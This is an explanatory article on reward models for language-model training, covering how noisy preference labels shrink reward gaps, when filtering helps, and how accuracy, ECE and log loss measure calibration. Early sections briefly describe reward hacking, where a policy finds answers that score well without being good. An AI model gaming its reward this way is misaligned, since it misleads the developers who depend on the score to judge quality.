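# Whether filtering noisy preference labels improves reward models, and how accuracy, reward gaps and calibration measure the effect

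## How reward models are trained on preference labels and scored

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to reflect how good the answer is. Companies that build language models use reward models because training produces far more answers than people could grade. A reward model learns from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers. A paid annotator, a user or another language model marks one answer as better. That answer is labeled "chosen" in the dataset, and the other is labeled "rejected".

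Some preference labels are wrong, and others compare answers so close in quality that the label is nearly random. The obvious remedy is to filter out the suspect pairs before training. Whether this improves the reward model depends partly on how it is scored, because researchers use several measures and a change in the training data can shift one while leaving another unchanged.

### From comparisons to a trained language model

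Reward models became widely used because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. To collect comparisons, OpenAI had contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A single ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs.

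The team then trained a reward model on the comparisons. They started with a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model already fine-tuned on example answers, removed the final layer, which predicts the next word, and trained the model to output a single score instead. Reward models are still normally built this way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives their size range as 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

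In the last step the reward model takes over from the annotators. The language model in training, which the literature calls the policy, writes an answer. The reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues did not maximise the raw score $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and answer $y$. They maximised

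$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the policy before this step, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting away from it. The penalty is there because a reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement. A policy under enough pressure will find answers that score well and are not good, a failure known as reward hacking or over-optimisation.

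InstructGPT was also trained on human-written answers, with supervised learning, before these steps. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic skipped that stage and considered only collecting feedback, fitting the reward model and reinforcement learning essential.

A reward model can also steer a language model without training it further. In best-of-N sampling, the language model generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one.

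Since 2022, developers have moved much of their reinforcement learning to rewards that a program can verify, such as a correct answer to a maths problem or code that passes its tests. They still use scalar reward models where no such check exists. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues that simple rules often cannot capture complex human preferences. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages and kept a learned reward model, one of the Skywork models, for the last stage, which targets concise, helpful and harmless answers. Over that stage, the policy's win rate rose from 38.6% to 53.0% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, a test in which another language model judges open-ended answers. The stage came last because its reward is the easiest to game, and the paper warns that a higher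 score does not always correspond to a better answer. *CodeScaler* (2026) presents a learned reward model even for code, which tests can often check, and applies it both during reinforcement learning and when a finished model generates solutions.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

An annotator's mark gives only a direction (this answer over that one), while the reward model has to output a number. The bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, derives it as follows. Suppose each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i / (p_i + p_j)$. Write each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, so that $r_i$ can be any real number, and divide top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected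 answer $y_r$ the probability becomes

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The quantity $\Delta$ is the reward gap, which many papers call the margin. It equals the log odds that a judge picks the chosen answer, so a gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2.2 means 90%.

The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 100 to every answer's score changes no probability, and a single score has no meaning on its own. Chang and colleagues ran their reward model on three public preference datasets. In one, chosen answers averaged −4.23 and rejected answers −8.41, while in another the averages were 9.60 and 2.95. The negative averages do not show that the first dataset has bad answers. Training only compares answers to the same prompt, so it does not set a common zero point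 across datasets, and Chang and colleagues tell readers to compare scores only within a dataset.

To fit the model, one chooses its parameters so that the recorded labels are as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising the average over the training pairs of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\Delta).$$

This log loss is 0.69 at a gap of zero, 0.11 at +2.2 and 2.31 at −2.2. Widening the gap on a pair the model already ranks correctly still lowers the loss, though by less and less, and never to zero.

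The gradient of the loss weights each pair by $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the pair's reward gap. The weight is 0.5 at a gap of zero, 0.1 at +2.2 and 0.9 at −2.2, so it is largest when the model's ranking contradicts the label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* is not quite right to describe it as largest when the two answers have similar scores. In clean data, the pairs with the largest weights are the model's mistakes, which training is meant to correct. But once a model ranks answers reasonably well, a pair with a wrong label also contradicts its ranking and gets the same heavy weight.

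The loss also ignores how strongly the annotator preferred one answer. Some datasets record this strength, but according to Lambert the most common practice is to discard it and keep only the direction. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from $\Delta$ inside the loss, so that strong preferences required wider gaps. The Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing returns. Under the standard loss, a model can learn that people prefer one kind of answer 70% of the time only from similar pairs with conflicting labels, so some of the disagreement in a dataset is useful information.

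### Wrong labels and the datasets that contain them

Label noise means labels that do not match the preference they should record, because of a mistake, an ambiguous pair or a bias, such as one toward long answers. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) simulates a simple form of noise by swapping the chosen and rejected answers of each pair with probability $p$. The share of swapped pairs is the flip rate. Real noise is probably not this uniform, since annotators make more mistakes on hard pairs than on easy ones.

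Someone who suspects a label is wrong can delete the pair, which is filtering, or swap the two answers to correct the label, which is label flipping. Filtering shrinks the dataset. Flipping preserves its size but makes a correct label wrong if the suspicion was mistaken. Liu and colleagues trained their Skywork models on only 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million, after a process that combined selection with new labelling. "Filtering" can also mean removing pairs for reasons unrelated to whether the labels are right. Chang and colleagues, for example, dropped about a third of one dataset because answers were missing, empty or otherwise degenerate.

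Four public datasets recur in this research:

- **Anthropic HH-RLHF** comes from Bai and colleagues. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with language models and at each turn picked one of two replies. For the helpfulness part they picked the more helpful reply, while for the harmlessness part they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful one, so a harmlessness label has to be read in reverse. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) counts 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.
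- **UltraFeedback** is synthetic: language models produced the answers and the rankings as well.
- **PKU-SafeRLHF**, from Peking University, concentrates on safety. Shen and colleagues found that 10,000 of its pairs did more for a reward model's safety score than 140,000 pairs from HH-RLHF.
- **HelpSteer2**, from Nvidia, rests on human ratings of answers, and Lambert lists it among the high-quality human datasets.

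### Accuracy, and what it leaves out

Reward models are usually scored by pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score ($\Delta > 0$). Guessing gives 50%. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into groups and reached 72.4% on the preferences of labellers whose data was used in training, and 69.6% on those of a held-out group. Their training labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so these accuracies are better than they look. Because the test labels are noisy too, even a perfect reward model would score well below 100% on them.

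RewardBench, the first public benchmark for reward models, uses the same format. Its prompts cover chat, safety and reasoning, each with one chosen and one rejected answer, and the score is accuracy. The best models now exceed 90%, but Liu and colleagues found that gains above about 80% did not consistently carry over to other benchmarks. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor with six domains. In five of them, a reward model must give its top score to the one correct answer out of four, which lowers the score from guessing to 25%. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on the new test than on the old one. One second-generation Skywork model, built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model, scores 93.7 on the old test and 78.2 on the new one.

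The sixth domain, Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model earns credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and also for a gap between right and wrong answers that exceeds the spread among the right ones. Everywhere else in the two benchmarks, a reward model gets full marks for a correct ranking, however small the gap.

A small invented example shows how much can hide behind that. Two reward models score the same five test pairs:

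| | Reward gaps on the five pairs | Accuracy | Mean gap | Mean log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +2.2, +2.2, +2.2, +2.2, −0.2 | 80% | 1.72 | 0.24 |
| Model B | +0.2, +0.2, +0.2, +0.2, −2.2 | 80% | −0.28 | 0.94 |

Both models rank four of the five pairs correctly, so both have an accuracy of 80%. Model A gives the chosen answer a 90% probability in the four pairs it ranks correctly and 45% in the fifth. Model B gives the chosen answer only 55% in the four pairs it ranks correctly and 10% in the fifth. Model B's log loss is worse than 0.69, which is the log loss of a model that gives every answer the same score.

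How much this matters depends on how the reward model is used. If a system generated only the two answers in each pair and kept the higher-scoring one, A and B would make identical choices. A reinforcement learning algorithm that uses the size of the reward would receive quite different signals from A and B, and B's strongest signal would be the mistaken one.

The mean gap should not replace accuracy for choosing between models, because a larger gap is better only if the confidence it expresses is warranted, that is, if the model is well calibrated. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match how often people really prefer the answer. Multiplying all of model A's scores by ten leaves accuracy at 80% and raises the mean gap to 17.2, but the log loss worsens from 0.24 to about 0.43 because the model now assigns a high probability to its one wrong prediction.

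Suppose a team filters its preference data, retrains its reward model and finds the same 80% accuracy as before. The new model may be just like the old one, or the team may have gone from model B to model A. The reverse experiment suggests that the second is possible. When Shen and colleagues deliberately flipped labels, accuracy held up well at flip rates that pushed the predicted probabilities towards 0.5. Filtering may therefore change a reward model even when its accuracy barely moves.

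## What the mathematics says label noise does to rankings and to reward gaps

Random label errors can shrink a reward model's reward gaps, moving its predicted probabilities towards 0.5, without changing how accurately it ranks responses. This follows from basic algebra, but the result for accuracy depends on assumptions that real preference data often violate.

### Random flips keep the ranking and shrink the gap

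Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, and some accident then swaps each recorded label with probability $e$, whatever the pair. A label in favour of A can arise in two ways: the judge prefers A and the label survives, or the judge prefers B and the label flips. Together these give

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p.$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) start from the same formula in *Provably Robust DPO*. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but they note that their approach extends to reward models.

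Subtracting one half from both sides gives $p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$. The factor $1-2e$ is positive when $e$ is below 0.5, so the majority of labels still favours the answer that people prefer. A learner with unlimited data that could fit each pair's probability separately would rank every pair as it would with clean labels, so its accuracy would not change.

Label noise changes the reward gap, because the standard loss fits the gap to the log odds of the recorded labels, $\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}$. The table gives the resulting gap.

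| True preference for A | Clean labels | $e = 0.1$ | $e = 0.2$ | $e = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.83 |
| 100% | no limit | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.85 |

Label noise shrinks wide gaps by a larger proportion than narrow ones. At a flip rate of 0.2, the narrow gap in the first row keeps about 60% of its size, while the gap of 4.60 keeps 29%. No gap can exceed $\ln 4 = 1.39$ at this flip rate, because even a unanimous preference appears in the data as an 80–20 split. The noise also makes a strong preference look much like an overwhelming one. The gaps in the 90% and 99% rows differ by 2.40 with clean labels and by 0.30 at $e = 0.2$.

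Some labels for the less popular answer reflect honest disagreement rather than error. When $p$ is 0.9, one honest judge in ten picks B under the Bradley-Terry model. The gap shrinks only when labels are swapped in addition to this disagreement.

Someone who knows $e$ can undo the shrinkage without deleting any labels. Chowdhury and colleagues multiply the loss on the recorded label by $1-e$, subtract $e$ times the loss on the reversed label, and divide the result by $1-2e$. On average, this equals the loss on clean labels. The earlier conservative DPO adds the second term instead of subtracting it. This guards against overconfidence, but on average it shrinks the gap as much as a second round of random flips at rate $e$ would. For $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, the gap falls from 1.05 to 0.59.

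### Why no single score fits the noisy labels

A reward model gives each answer one score, so the gap from A to C equals the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two preference probabilities among three answers therefore determine the third. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives the formula. If people prefer A to B with probability 0.9, and B to C with probability 0.9, the odds are 9 to 1 for each pair. Multiplying them gives odds of 81 to 1 for A over C, so people should prefer A to C 98.8% of the time.

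Flipping labels at a rate of $e = 0.2$ changes these probabilities to 74%, 74% and 79.3%. The implied gaps between neighbouring answers are now 1.05 each and sum to 2.09, but the implied gap between A and C is only 1.34, so no set of scores fits all three. If the data contain the three comparisons in equal numbers, the best fit spaces neighbouring answers 0.82 apart, which puts neighbours too close together and A and C too far apart.

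This compromise preserves the order A, B, C. That is always true when the data compare every pair of answers equally often, because the better answer still wins more of its comparisons. But Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that preference datasets typically compare each answer with only one other.

With such uneven comparisons, the learned ranking can be wrong even with unlimited data. Suppose answers A, B, C and D have true scores of 4.5, 4, 2 and 0, and the data compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. Clean labels recover the scores. At $e = 0.2$, the gap between A and D shrinks from 4.5 to 1.35, while the two gaps of 2 shrink only to 0.99 each. B then scores 1.97 above D and ranks above A, even though A is better. A real reward model shares its parameters across all answers, so how often this happens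 in practice is an empirical question. But the claim that random flips leave rankings intact holds only for a learner that can fit each pair independently.

### What limited data adds

Flips also make the labels less informative. At $e = 0.3$ a 90–10 preference looks like 66–34, and a small sample can easily point the wrong way. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for their corrected loss and a simplified class of policies, the error is at most of order

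$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. To hold this bound steady, the dataset must grow by a factor of $1/(1-2e)^2$, which is 2.8 at a flip rate of 0.2, 6.25 at 0.3 and 25 at 0.4.

The factor can also be used to estimate roughly how many clean pairs a noisy dataset is worth. A hundred pairs with 20 flipped labels are worth about 36 clean pairs. A perfect filter would delete the 20 flipped pairs and leave 80 clean ones. A filter that deletes 10 flipped pairs and 20 correct ones leaves 70 pairs with 10 flips, which are again worth about 36, so it gains nothing despite catching half the errors. This estimate comes from an upper bound and assumes uniform noise, so the exact break-even point matters less than its existence.

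Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the improvement attainable with a reward model grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, unless a limit on how far the policy may drift binds first. This holds with or without Bradley-Terry noise in the labels. To test it, they labelled up to 300,000 pairs with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, which stood in for the truth, and trained much smaller reward models on the labels. In the noisy version they drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probability, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The results still followed the same curve, but less closely. For the smallest model, under best-of-N sampling, $R^2$ fell from 0.992 to 0.951. They suspect that it takes more comparisons to average out the noise.

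This result is less reassuring than the 33.6% figure makes it seem. $R^2$ describes the shape of the curve, not its height, so it doesn't measure how much the noise reduced quality. The noise also came from genuine disagreement concentrated on close pairs, which is consistent with the Bradley-Terry model.

### Ambiguous pairs and the regret bounds

Much of the case for filtering concerns close calls rather than mistakes. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) bound the regret, which is the true reward lost, on average over prompts, by picking the answer the reward model scores highest instead of the best one. The bound depends on how rare close calls are. They assume that the share of prompts on which the best answer beats a rival with probability within $t$ of one half is at most a constant times $t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$. An $\alpha$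 near 1 means almost no close calls, and an $\alpha$ near 0 puts no restriction on them.

If $E$ is the mean squared error of the estimated rewards, regret is at most of order $E^{1/(3-2\alpha)}$ under the assumption and $E^{1/3}$ without it. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.22 without the assumption, 0.10 at $\alpha = 0.5$, and close to 0.01 as $\alpha$ approaches 1. When the best answer wins clearly, it can still get the highest estimated reward even if the estimates are off by a fair amount.

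They also ran simulations with two possible answers per prompt and 16,384 training pairs. They replaced the true preference probability with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6 for between 10% and 80% of the pairs, then tested the network on clean data. Regret rose and became more variable as the share of ambiguous pairs increased. They read this as support for careful curation and possibly for filtering out ambiguous pairs.

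The simulations support a narrower conclusion, that the extra regret comes from limited data. The replaced probabilities average one half, so if the affected pairs are a random selection, making 80% of all pairs ambiguous produces the same labels as a flip rate of 0.4. With unlimited data, a learner would still rank the answers as well as it would from clean labels. By the exchange rate above, the 16,384 pairs were equivalent to about 650 clean ones.

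The theorem also does not establish that filtering helps. Its condition concerns the prompts on which the reward model will have to choose, and deleting close pairs from the training set does not make those prompts easier. Deletion can also violate another assumption of the theorem, that the data compare every answer with the others often enough. In the paper's example, a single comparison links the fourth of four answers to the rest. One factor in the bound on the reward error then grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, so the bound no longer tightens as data are added.

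Sun and colleagues give a reason to keep close pairs. In their analysis, the error in an estimated gap is the error in the estimated preference probability $p$ divided by roughly $p(1-p)$. An error of one percentage point moves the gap by 0.04 when $p$ is 0.5, by 0.11 when $p$ is 0.9 and by about 1 when $p$ is 0.99. They conclude that comparisons should pair answers with fairly similar rewards. Removing close pairs from a dataset may make the best answer easier to identify but leave the size of the gaps poorly estimated.

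### Errors that depend on the pair

Suppose that the worse answer is longer in 20% of pairs, that annotators prefer it in 70% of those pairs, and that they label all other pairs correctly. The overall flip rate is 14%. Uniform flips at that rate would not change an ideal learner's accuracy, but here a learner that can distinguish the affected pairs ranks all of them wrongly, and more data makes that error more certain. Label noise reverses an ideal learner's rankings when the flip rate exceeds 50% within a group of pairs the learner can distinguish.

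A correction that assumes one flip rate for the whole dataset cannot fix this. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss that estimates a flip rate for each pair, gives no weight to a pair with a rate of 0.5, and can train against the given label when the rate is above 0.5. How well this works depends on how accurate the estimated rates are.

Errors that cluster on close pairs do less harm. Sun and colleagues assume that the chance of a correct label rises with the true gap $\Delta$, and in their experiments they set it to $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. The learned gap is then exactly $\beta$ times the true gap for every pair. The gap between responses A and C still equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, so one set of scores fits the labels perfectly.

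The hard part for any filter is recognising a wrong label in the first place. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair a reliability $w$, the chance that its label passes on the true preference instead of the opposite. The probability of the label that the annotator recorded is

$$\tfrac12 + \left(w - \tfrac12\right) m,$$

where $m$ runs from −1 to 1 and measures how strongly the model agrees with the label. They then ask how well anyone could tell a faithful label ($w = 1$) from a reversed one ($w = 0$) after seeing it once, if both were equally likely beforehand. Even with perfect knowledge of the true gap $\Delta$, the error rate cannot fall below $1/(1+e^{|\Delta|})$. That is 10% at a gap of 2.2, 27% at a gap of 1, and 50%, no better than guessing, at a gap of zero. Finding every flip in a dataset of $n$ pairs takes gaps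 of order $\ln n$, about 11.5 for 100,000 pairs, which amounts to near-unanimous preferences throughout.

This limit matters for the gap as well as for the ranking. Among 100 similar pairs with $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, on average 74 labels favour the better answer and 26 contradict it. Of those 26, 18 are flips and 8 are honest minority votes. A filter that deletes all 26 leaves a unanimous dataset, which puts no upper limit on the gap, so training pushes it past the true value of 2.20. Deleting 13 of them gives a gap of 1.74, and deleting 18 restores roughly the right one. Any filter that removes disagreement should therefore widen the gap, whether or not the new gap is closer to the truth.

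### Noise in the test labels

Test labels come from the same kind of annotators. Let $a$ be the model's true accuracy and $e$ the flip rate in the test set. The model agrees with a test label when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent the measured accuracy is

$$(1-e)\,a + e\,(1-a) = e + (1-2e)\,a.$$

When a quarter of the test labels are flipped ($e = 0.25$), a perfect model scores 75%, and a true improvement from 85% to 90% is measured as a rise from 67.5% to 70%, half the real gain. The mean reward gap on the test set shrinks by the same factor, $1-2e$, because each flipped pair contributes its gap with the wrong sign.

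Label noise shrinks the measured gain but not the sampling error. On 8,552 test pairs, the size of the HH-RLHF test split, a measured accuracy of 67.5% has a standard error of 0.51 percentage points, or a 95% interval of about ±1 point. For the difference between two models tested on separate samples of that size, the interval is about ±1.4 points. The 2.5-point rise is well above that margin, but a true gain of two points would be measured as one point and could be mistaken for chance. Testing both models on the same pairs narrows the interval, to about ±0.7 points if they rank only a tenth of the pairs differently.

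The independence assumption can fail in a way that inflates the model's measured accuracy. If annotators favour long answers in both the training and the test data, a reward model that has learned the bias agrees with the test labels that the bias made wrong. Removing the bias from the training data could then improve the model but lower its measured accuracy.

Filtering the test set can also raise a model's measured accuracy without any change to the model. If cleaning lowers the test set's flip rate from 0.25 to 0.1, the measured accuracy of a model with a true accuracy of 85% rises from 67.5% to 78%. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the training data by comparing an old model on the old test set with a new model on a cleaned one.

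### When the ranking is all that matters

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only order consistency, meaning that it scores one answer above another whenever the first has a higher true reward, and need not predict preference probabilities accurately. An order-consistent model's scores are a strictly increasing function of the true rewards, so the answer with the highest true reward also gets the highest score.

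The argument is sound for best-of-N sampling. The system keeps the top answer whether it leads by 2.20 or by 0.66, so shrinking the gaps does no harm if the order holds. Sun and colleagues say the argument also covers contextual bandits, problems in which a system picks one action per situation. It does if the system always takes the action with the highest score.

Their formal guarantee for noisy labels is much weaker than this reasoning. It applies only to a model that agrees with more than 85% of the noisy labels, which is impossible when a quarter of them are random flips. Even if the model agrees with 99% of the labels and annotators are at least 97% reliable on nearly every pair, it guarantees only that the model orders about 60% of pairs correctly. Noise can also hurt best-of-N, even though best-of-N needs only the order. In their experiments, where the noise never reversed a majority,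 answers chosen by best-of-500 got worse as the annotation error rate rose from 5% to 38%, presumably because 40,000 labels were too few to recover the order.

An order-consistent reward model can still rank policies wrongly when a system averages its scores, as reinforcement learning does. Suppose one policy always produces answers 2 points better than a reference answer, while another produces answers 5 points better half the time and equal to the reference otherwise. The second policy has the higher true average, 2.5 against 2. A reward model that compresses gaps as in the table's $e = 0.2$ column gives the first policy an average of 0.99 and the second 0.68, so it ranks the two policies in the wrong order even though it ranks every answer correctly.

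The size of the reward gap also matters because training penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting policy, with weight $\beta$. The best policy under that penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. With $\beta = 1$ and two answers that start out equally likely, the policy gives the better one 90% of the time if the gap is 2.20 and 74% of the time if it is 1.05. A lower $\beta$ can compensate when all gaps have shrunk by the same factor, but uniform label flips compress wide gaps more than narrow ones, and no single $\beta$ can reverse that.

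## How calibration is measured, and how well calibrated reward models are

Researchers check whether reward gaps are the right size by comparing the probabilities they imply with how often people prefer the first answer in a pair. A single label shows only which answer someone preferred, so measuring how often requires grouping many pairs with similar predictions. A reward model is calibrated if people prefer the first answer in a fraction $p$ of the pairs where the model predicts they will with probability $p$.

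The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins, often ten of equal width, and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,f_m - \hat p_m\,\bigr|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $n$ is the total, $\hat p_m$ is the average prediction in the bin, and $f_m$ is the share of cases in which people preferred the first answer.

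### Computing ECE on ten pairs

In an invented test set of ten pairs, the model's two scores differ by 2.94 in five pairs and by 0.62 in the other five. A difference of 2.94 gives the higher-scoring answer a 95% probability of being the chosen one, and it is the chosen one in four of those five pairs. A difference of 0.62 gives it a 65% probability, and it is the chosen one in three of the five. The model's accuracy across all ten pairs is 70%.

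Preference datasets usually store the chosen answer first. If the pairs are entered into the formula in that order, the first answer is always the preferred one, so $f_m$ is 100% in every bin. The sum then reduces to 1 minus the average probability of the chosen answer, which is 0.35 here. Shen and colleagues point out that only a perfect and completely certain model could reach zero by this calculation. Doubling every reward gap makes this model more overconfident, yet the figure falls from 0.35 to 0.32, so a team whose filter had only widened the gaps could report better calibration.

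Shen and colleagues repair this by entering each pair twice, once in each order, with label 1 when the chosen answer comes first and 0 when it comes second. The ten pairs become 20 entries:

| Predicted probability for the first answer | Entries | First answer preferred | Observed frequency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 0.15 |
| 35% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.05 |
| 65% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.05 |
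| 95% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.15 |

The bins are equally full, so ECE is the plain average of the differences, 0.10. Doubling every reward gap now raises it to 0.19, as it should. An older method, which Shen and colleagues trace to Pikus and colleagues (2023), takes the larger of the two probabilities in each pair as the model's confidence. It gives the same ECE but covers only the range from 50% to 100%.

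*RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of reward models, also enters pairs in both orders. This makes the plot of observed frequency against prediction look the same when rotated half a turn about its centre. An overconfident model gives a curve flatter than the diagonal, and an underconfident model gives an S-shape. Some recent work still uses a fixed order. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which studies reward learning outside language modelling, always puts the preferred item second, so its calibration plots cover only half of the probability range.

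### Wide gaps and calibrated gaps

In the ten-pair example the gaps are too wide. Temperature scaling, a method usually credited to a 2017 paper by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, corrects this by dividing every gap by one positive number $T$:

$$p = \sigma(\Delta / T).$$

A $T$ above 1 narrows the gaps and a $T$ below 1 widens them. With $T = 2$, the predictions of 95% and 65% become 81% and 58%, ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.02, and the mean reward gap halves from 0.95 to 0.47. Accuracy stays at 70% because dividing by a positive number never changes which answer scores higher.

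Best-of-N sampling therefore picks the same answers at any $T$, and dividing $\beta$ by the same $T$ cancels its effect on reinforcement learning. A larger mean reward gap alone is not evidence of a better model.

The gap between two responses' rewards should be small when people really disagree about which response is better. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares a Bradley-Terry model trained on hard labels, which record only the winner, with one trained on soft labels, which preserve the disagreement among annotators. The model trained on soft labels produces smaller gaps.

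To choose $T$, one minimises the log loss on held-out labelled pairs. The set can be small because only one number is being fitted. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), which studies language models' confidence in their own answers, uses 300 questions and tries 311 values between 0.1 and 50. The pairs used to fit $T$ should not also be used to test it. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) fits a separate temperature for each reward model on 11,026 pairs, then reports losses on 11,535 pairs with different prompts. Fitting each model's temperature first also makes sense when comparing training sets, since any remaining difference in loss can't be due to the overall scale of the scores.

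Choosing $T$ by ECE instead would be risky, because the result can depend on the bins. A huge $T$ pushes every prediction toward 50%. If one bin straddles 50%, as the middle one of eleven equal bins does, all the predictions fall into it and ECE drops to zero. With ten equal bins, 50% is the boundary between two bins, so the predictions are split between them and ECE approaches the accuracy minus 50%, which is 0.20 in the ten-pair example.

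A single $T$ also cannot undo the compression that random label flips cause, because flips shrink wide gaps by a larger factor than narrow ones. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it corrects predictions with whatever non-decreasing curve best fits the observed frequencies. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) tests both methods on process reward models, which score the steps of a solution instead of the finished answer. After a curved correction to preference pairs, the gap between answers A and C may no longer equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If so, no set of scores for individual answers can reproduce the corrected gaps. A person can still use the corrected probabilities, but a reinforcement learning algorithm needs one score per answer.

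### What a low ECE can hide

A model that gives both answers in every pair the same score has learned nothing, but its ECE is exactly zero. It predicts 50% every time, and when each pair is entered in both orders, people prefer the first answer in exactly half of the entries. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), another paper on process reward models, notes more generally that a binned measure goes to zero for any predictor that always returns the average of the dataset.

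A real model came close to this. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), on reward models for machine-learning agents, applies temperature scaling to a model called Kev-9B. This lowers its ECE from 0.345 to 0.025, but its accuracy stays at 54.5% and its log loss of 0.685 is barely below the 0.693 of a constant 50% prediction. ForeCritic, the model the paper introduces, has an ECE of 0.025 without any scaling, with an accuracy of 79.4% and a log loss of 0.436. The difference matters when a system acts only on confident predictions. With a threshold of 95%, ForeCritic still decides 25.2% of the cases and gets 97.3% of those right, while the scaled Kev-9B decides none once the threshold passes 60%.

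The measured calibration error also depends on the bins. With a single bin, every reward model would have a calibration error of zero, because each pair is entered twice, with predictions $p$ and $1-p$, so the average prediction and the observed frequency are both 50%. Wide bins let overestimates and underestimates cancel, while narrow bins can hold so few pairs that chance alone produces an error. In a bin of 50 pairs with a true preference rate of 80%, the observed frequency differs from the true rate by about 0.045 on average, so even a perfectly calibrated model would appear to be off by that much. Entering each pair twice does not reduce this error, because the second copy adds no information.

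Log loss and the Brier score need no bins. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, which is $(1-p)^2$ for a pair in which the chosen answer gets probability $p$. Neither loss depends on the order in which the file lists a pair's two answers. Both are lowest, on average, when the prediction equals the true preference rate. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves this for language models that judge answers and receive a reward based on either measure (for the log version, up to a limit on extreme probabilities). Always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.693, which are useful baselines.

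However, neither measure isolates calibration. The ten-pair model has a Brier score of 0.213, and replacing its predictions with the observed frequencies, 80% and 60%, would lower the score only to 0.200. The remaining 0.200 comes from variation in the labels among pairs to which the model gives the same probability, so only a model that can tell those pairs apart could reduce it. If people split 90–10 on every pair, even a perfect model has a Brier score of 0.09. Two Brier scores are therefore comparable only on the same test set. Reading ECE alongside accuracy and one of these losses shows whether a poor loss comes from reward gaps of the wrong size or from weak discrimination.

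### Calibrated to whose labels?

All these measures depend on the labels in the test set. In the earlier example, people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, but randomly flipping 20% of the labels reduces this to 74% in the data. The table compares two models on many such pairs.

| Prediction for A | Clean test labels | Test labels with 20% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | correct; log loss 0.33 | 0.16 too confident; log loss 0.68 |
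| 0.74 | 0.16 too cautious; log loss 0.41 | correct; log loss 0.57 |

Both models rank A above B, so they have equal accuracy on either set of labels. ECE and log loss are both lower for the 0.90 model on clean labels and for the 0.74 model on noisy ones.

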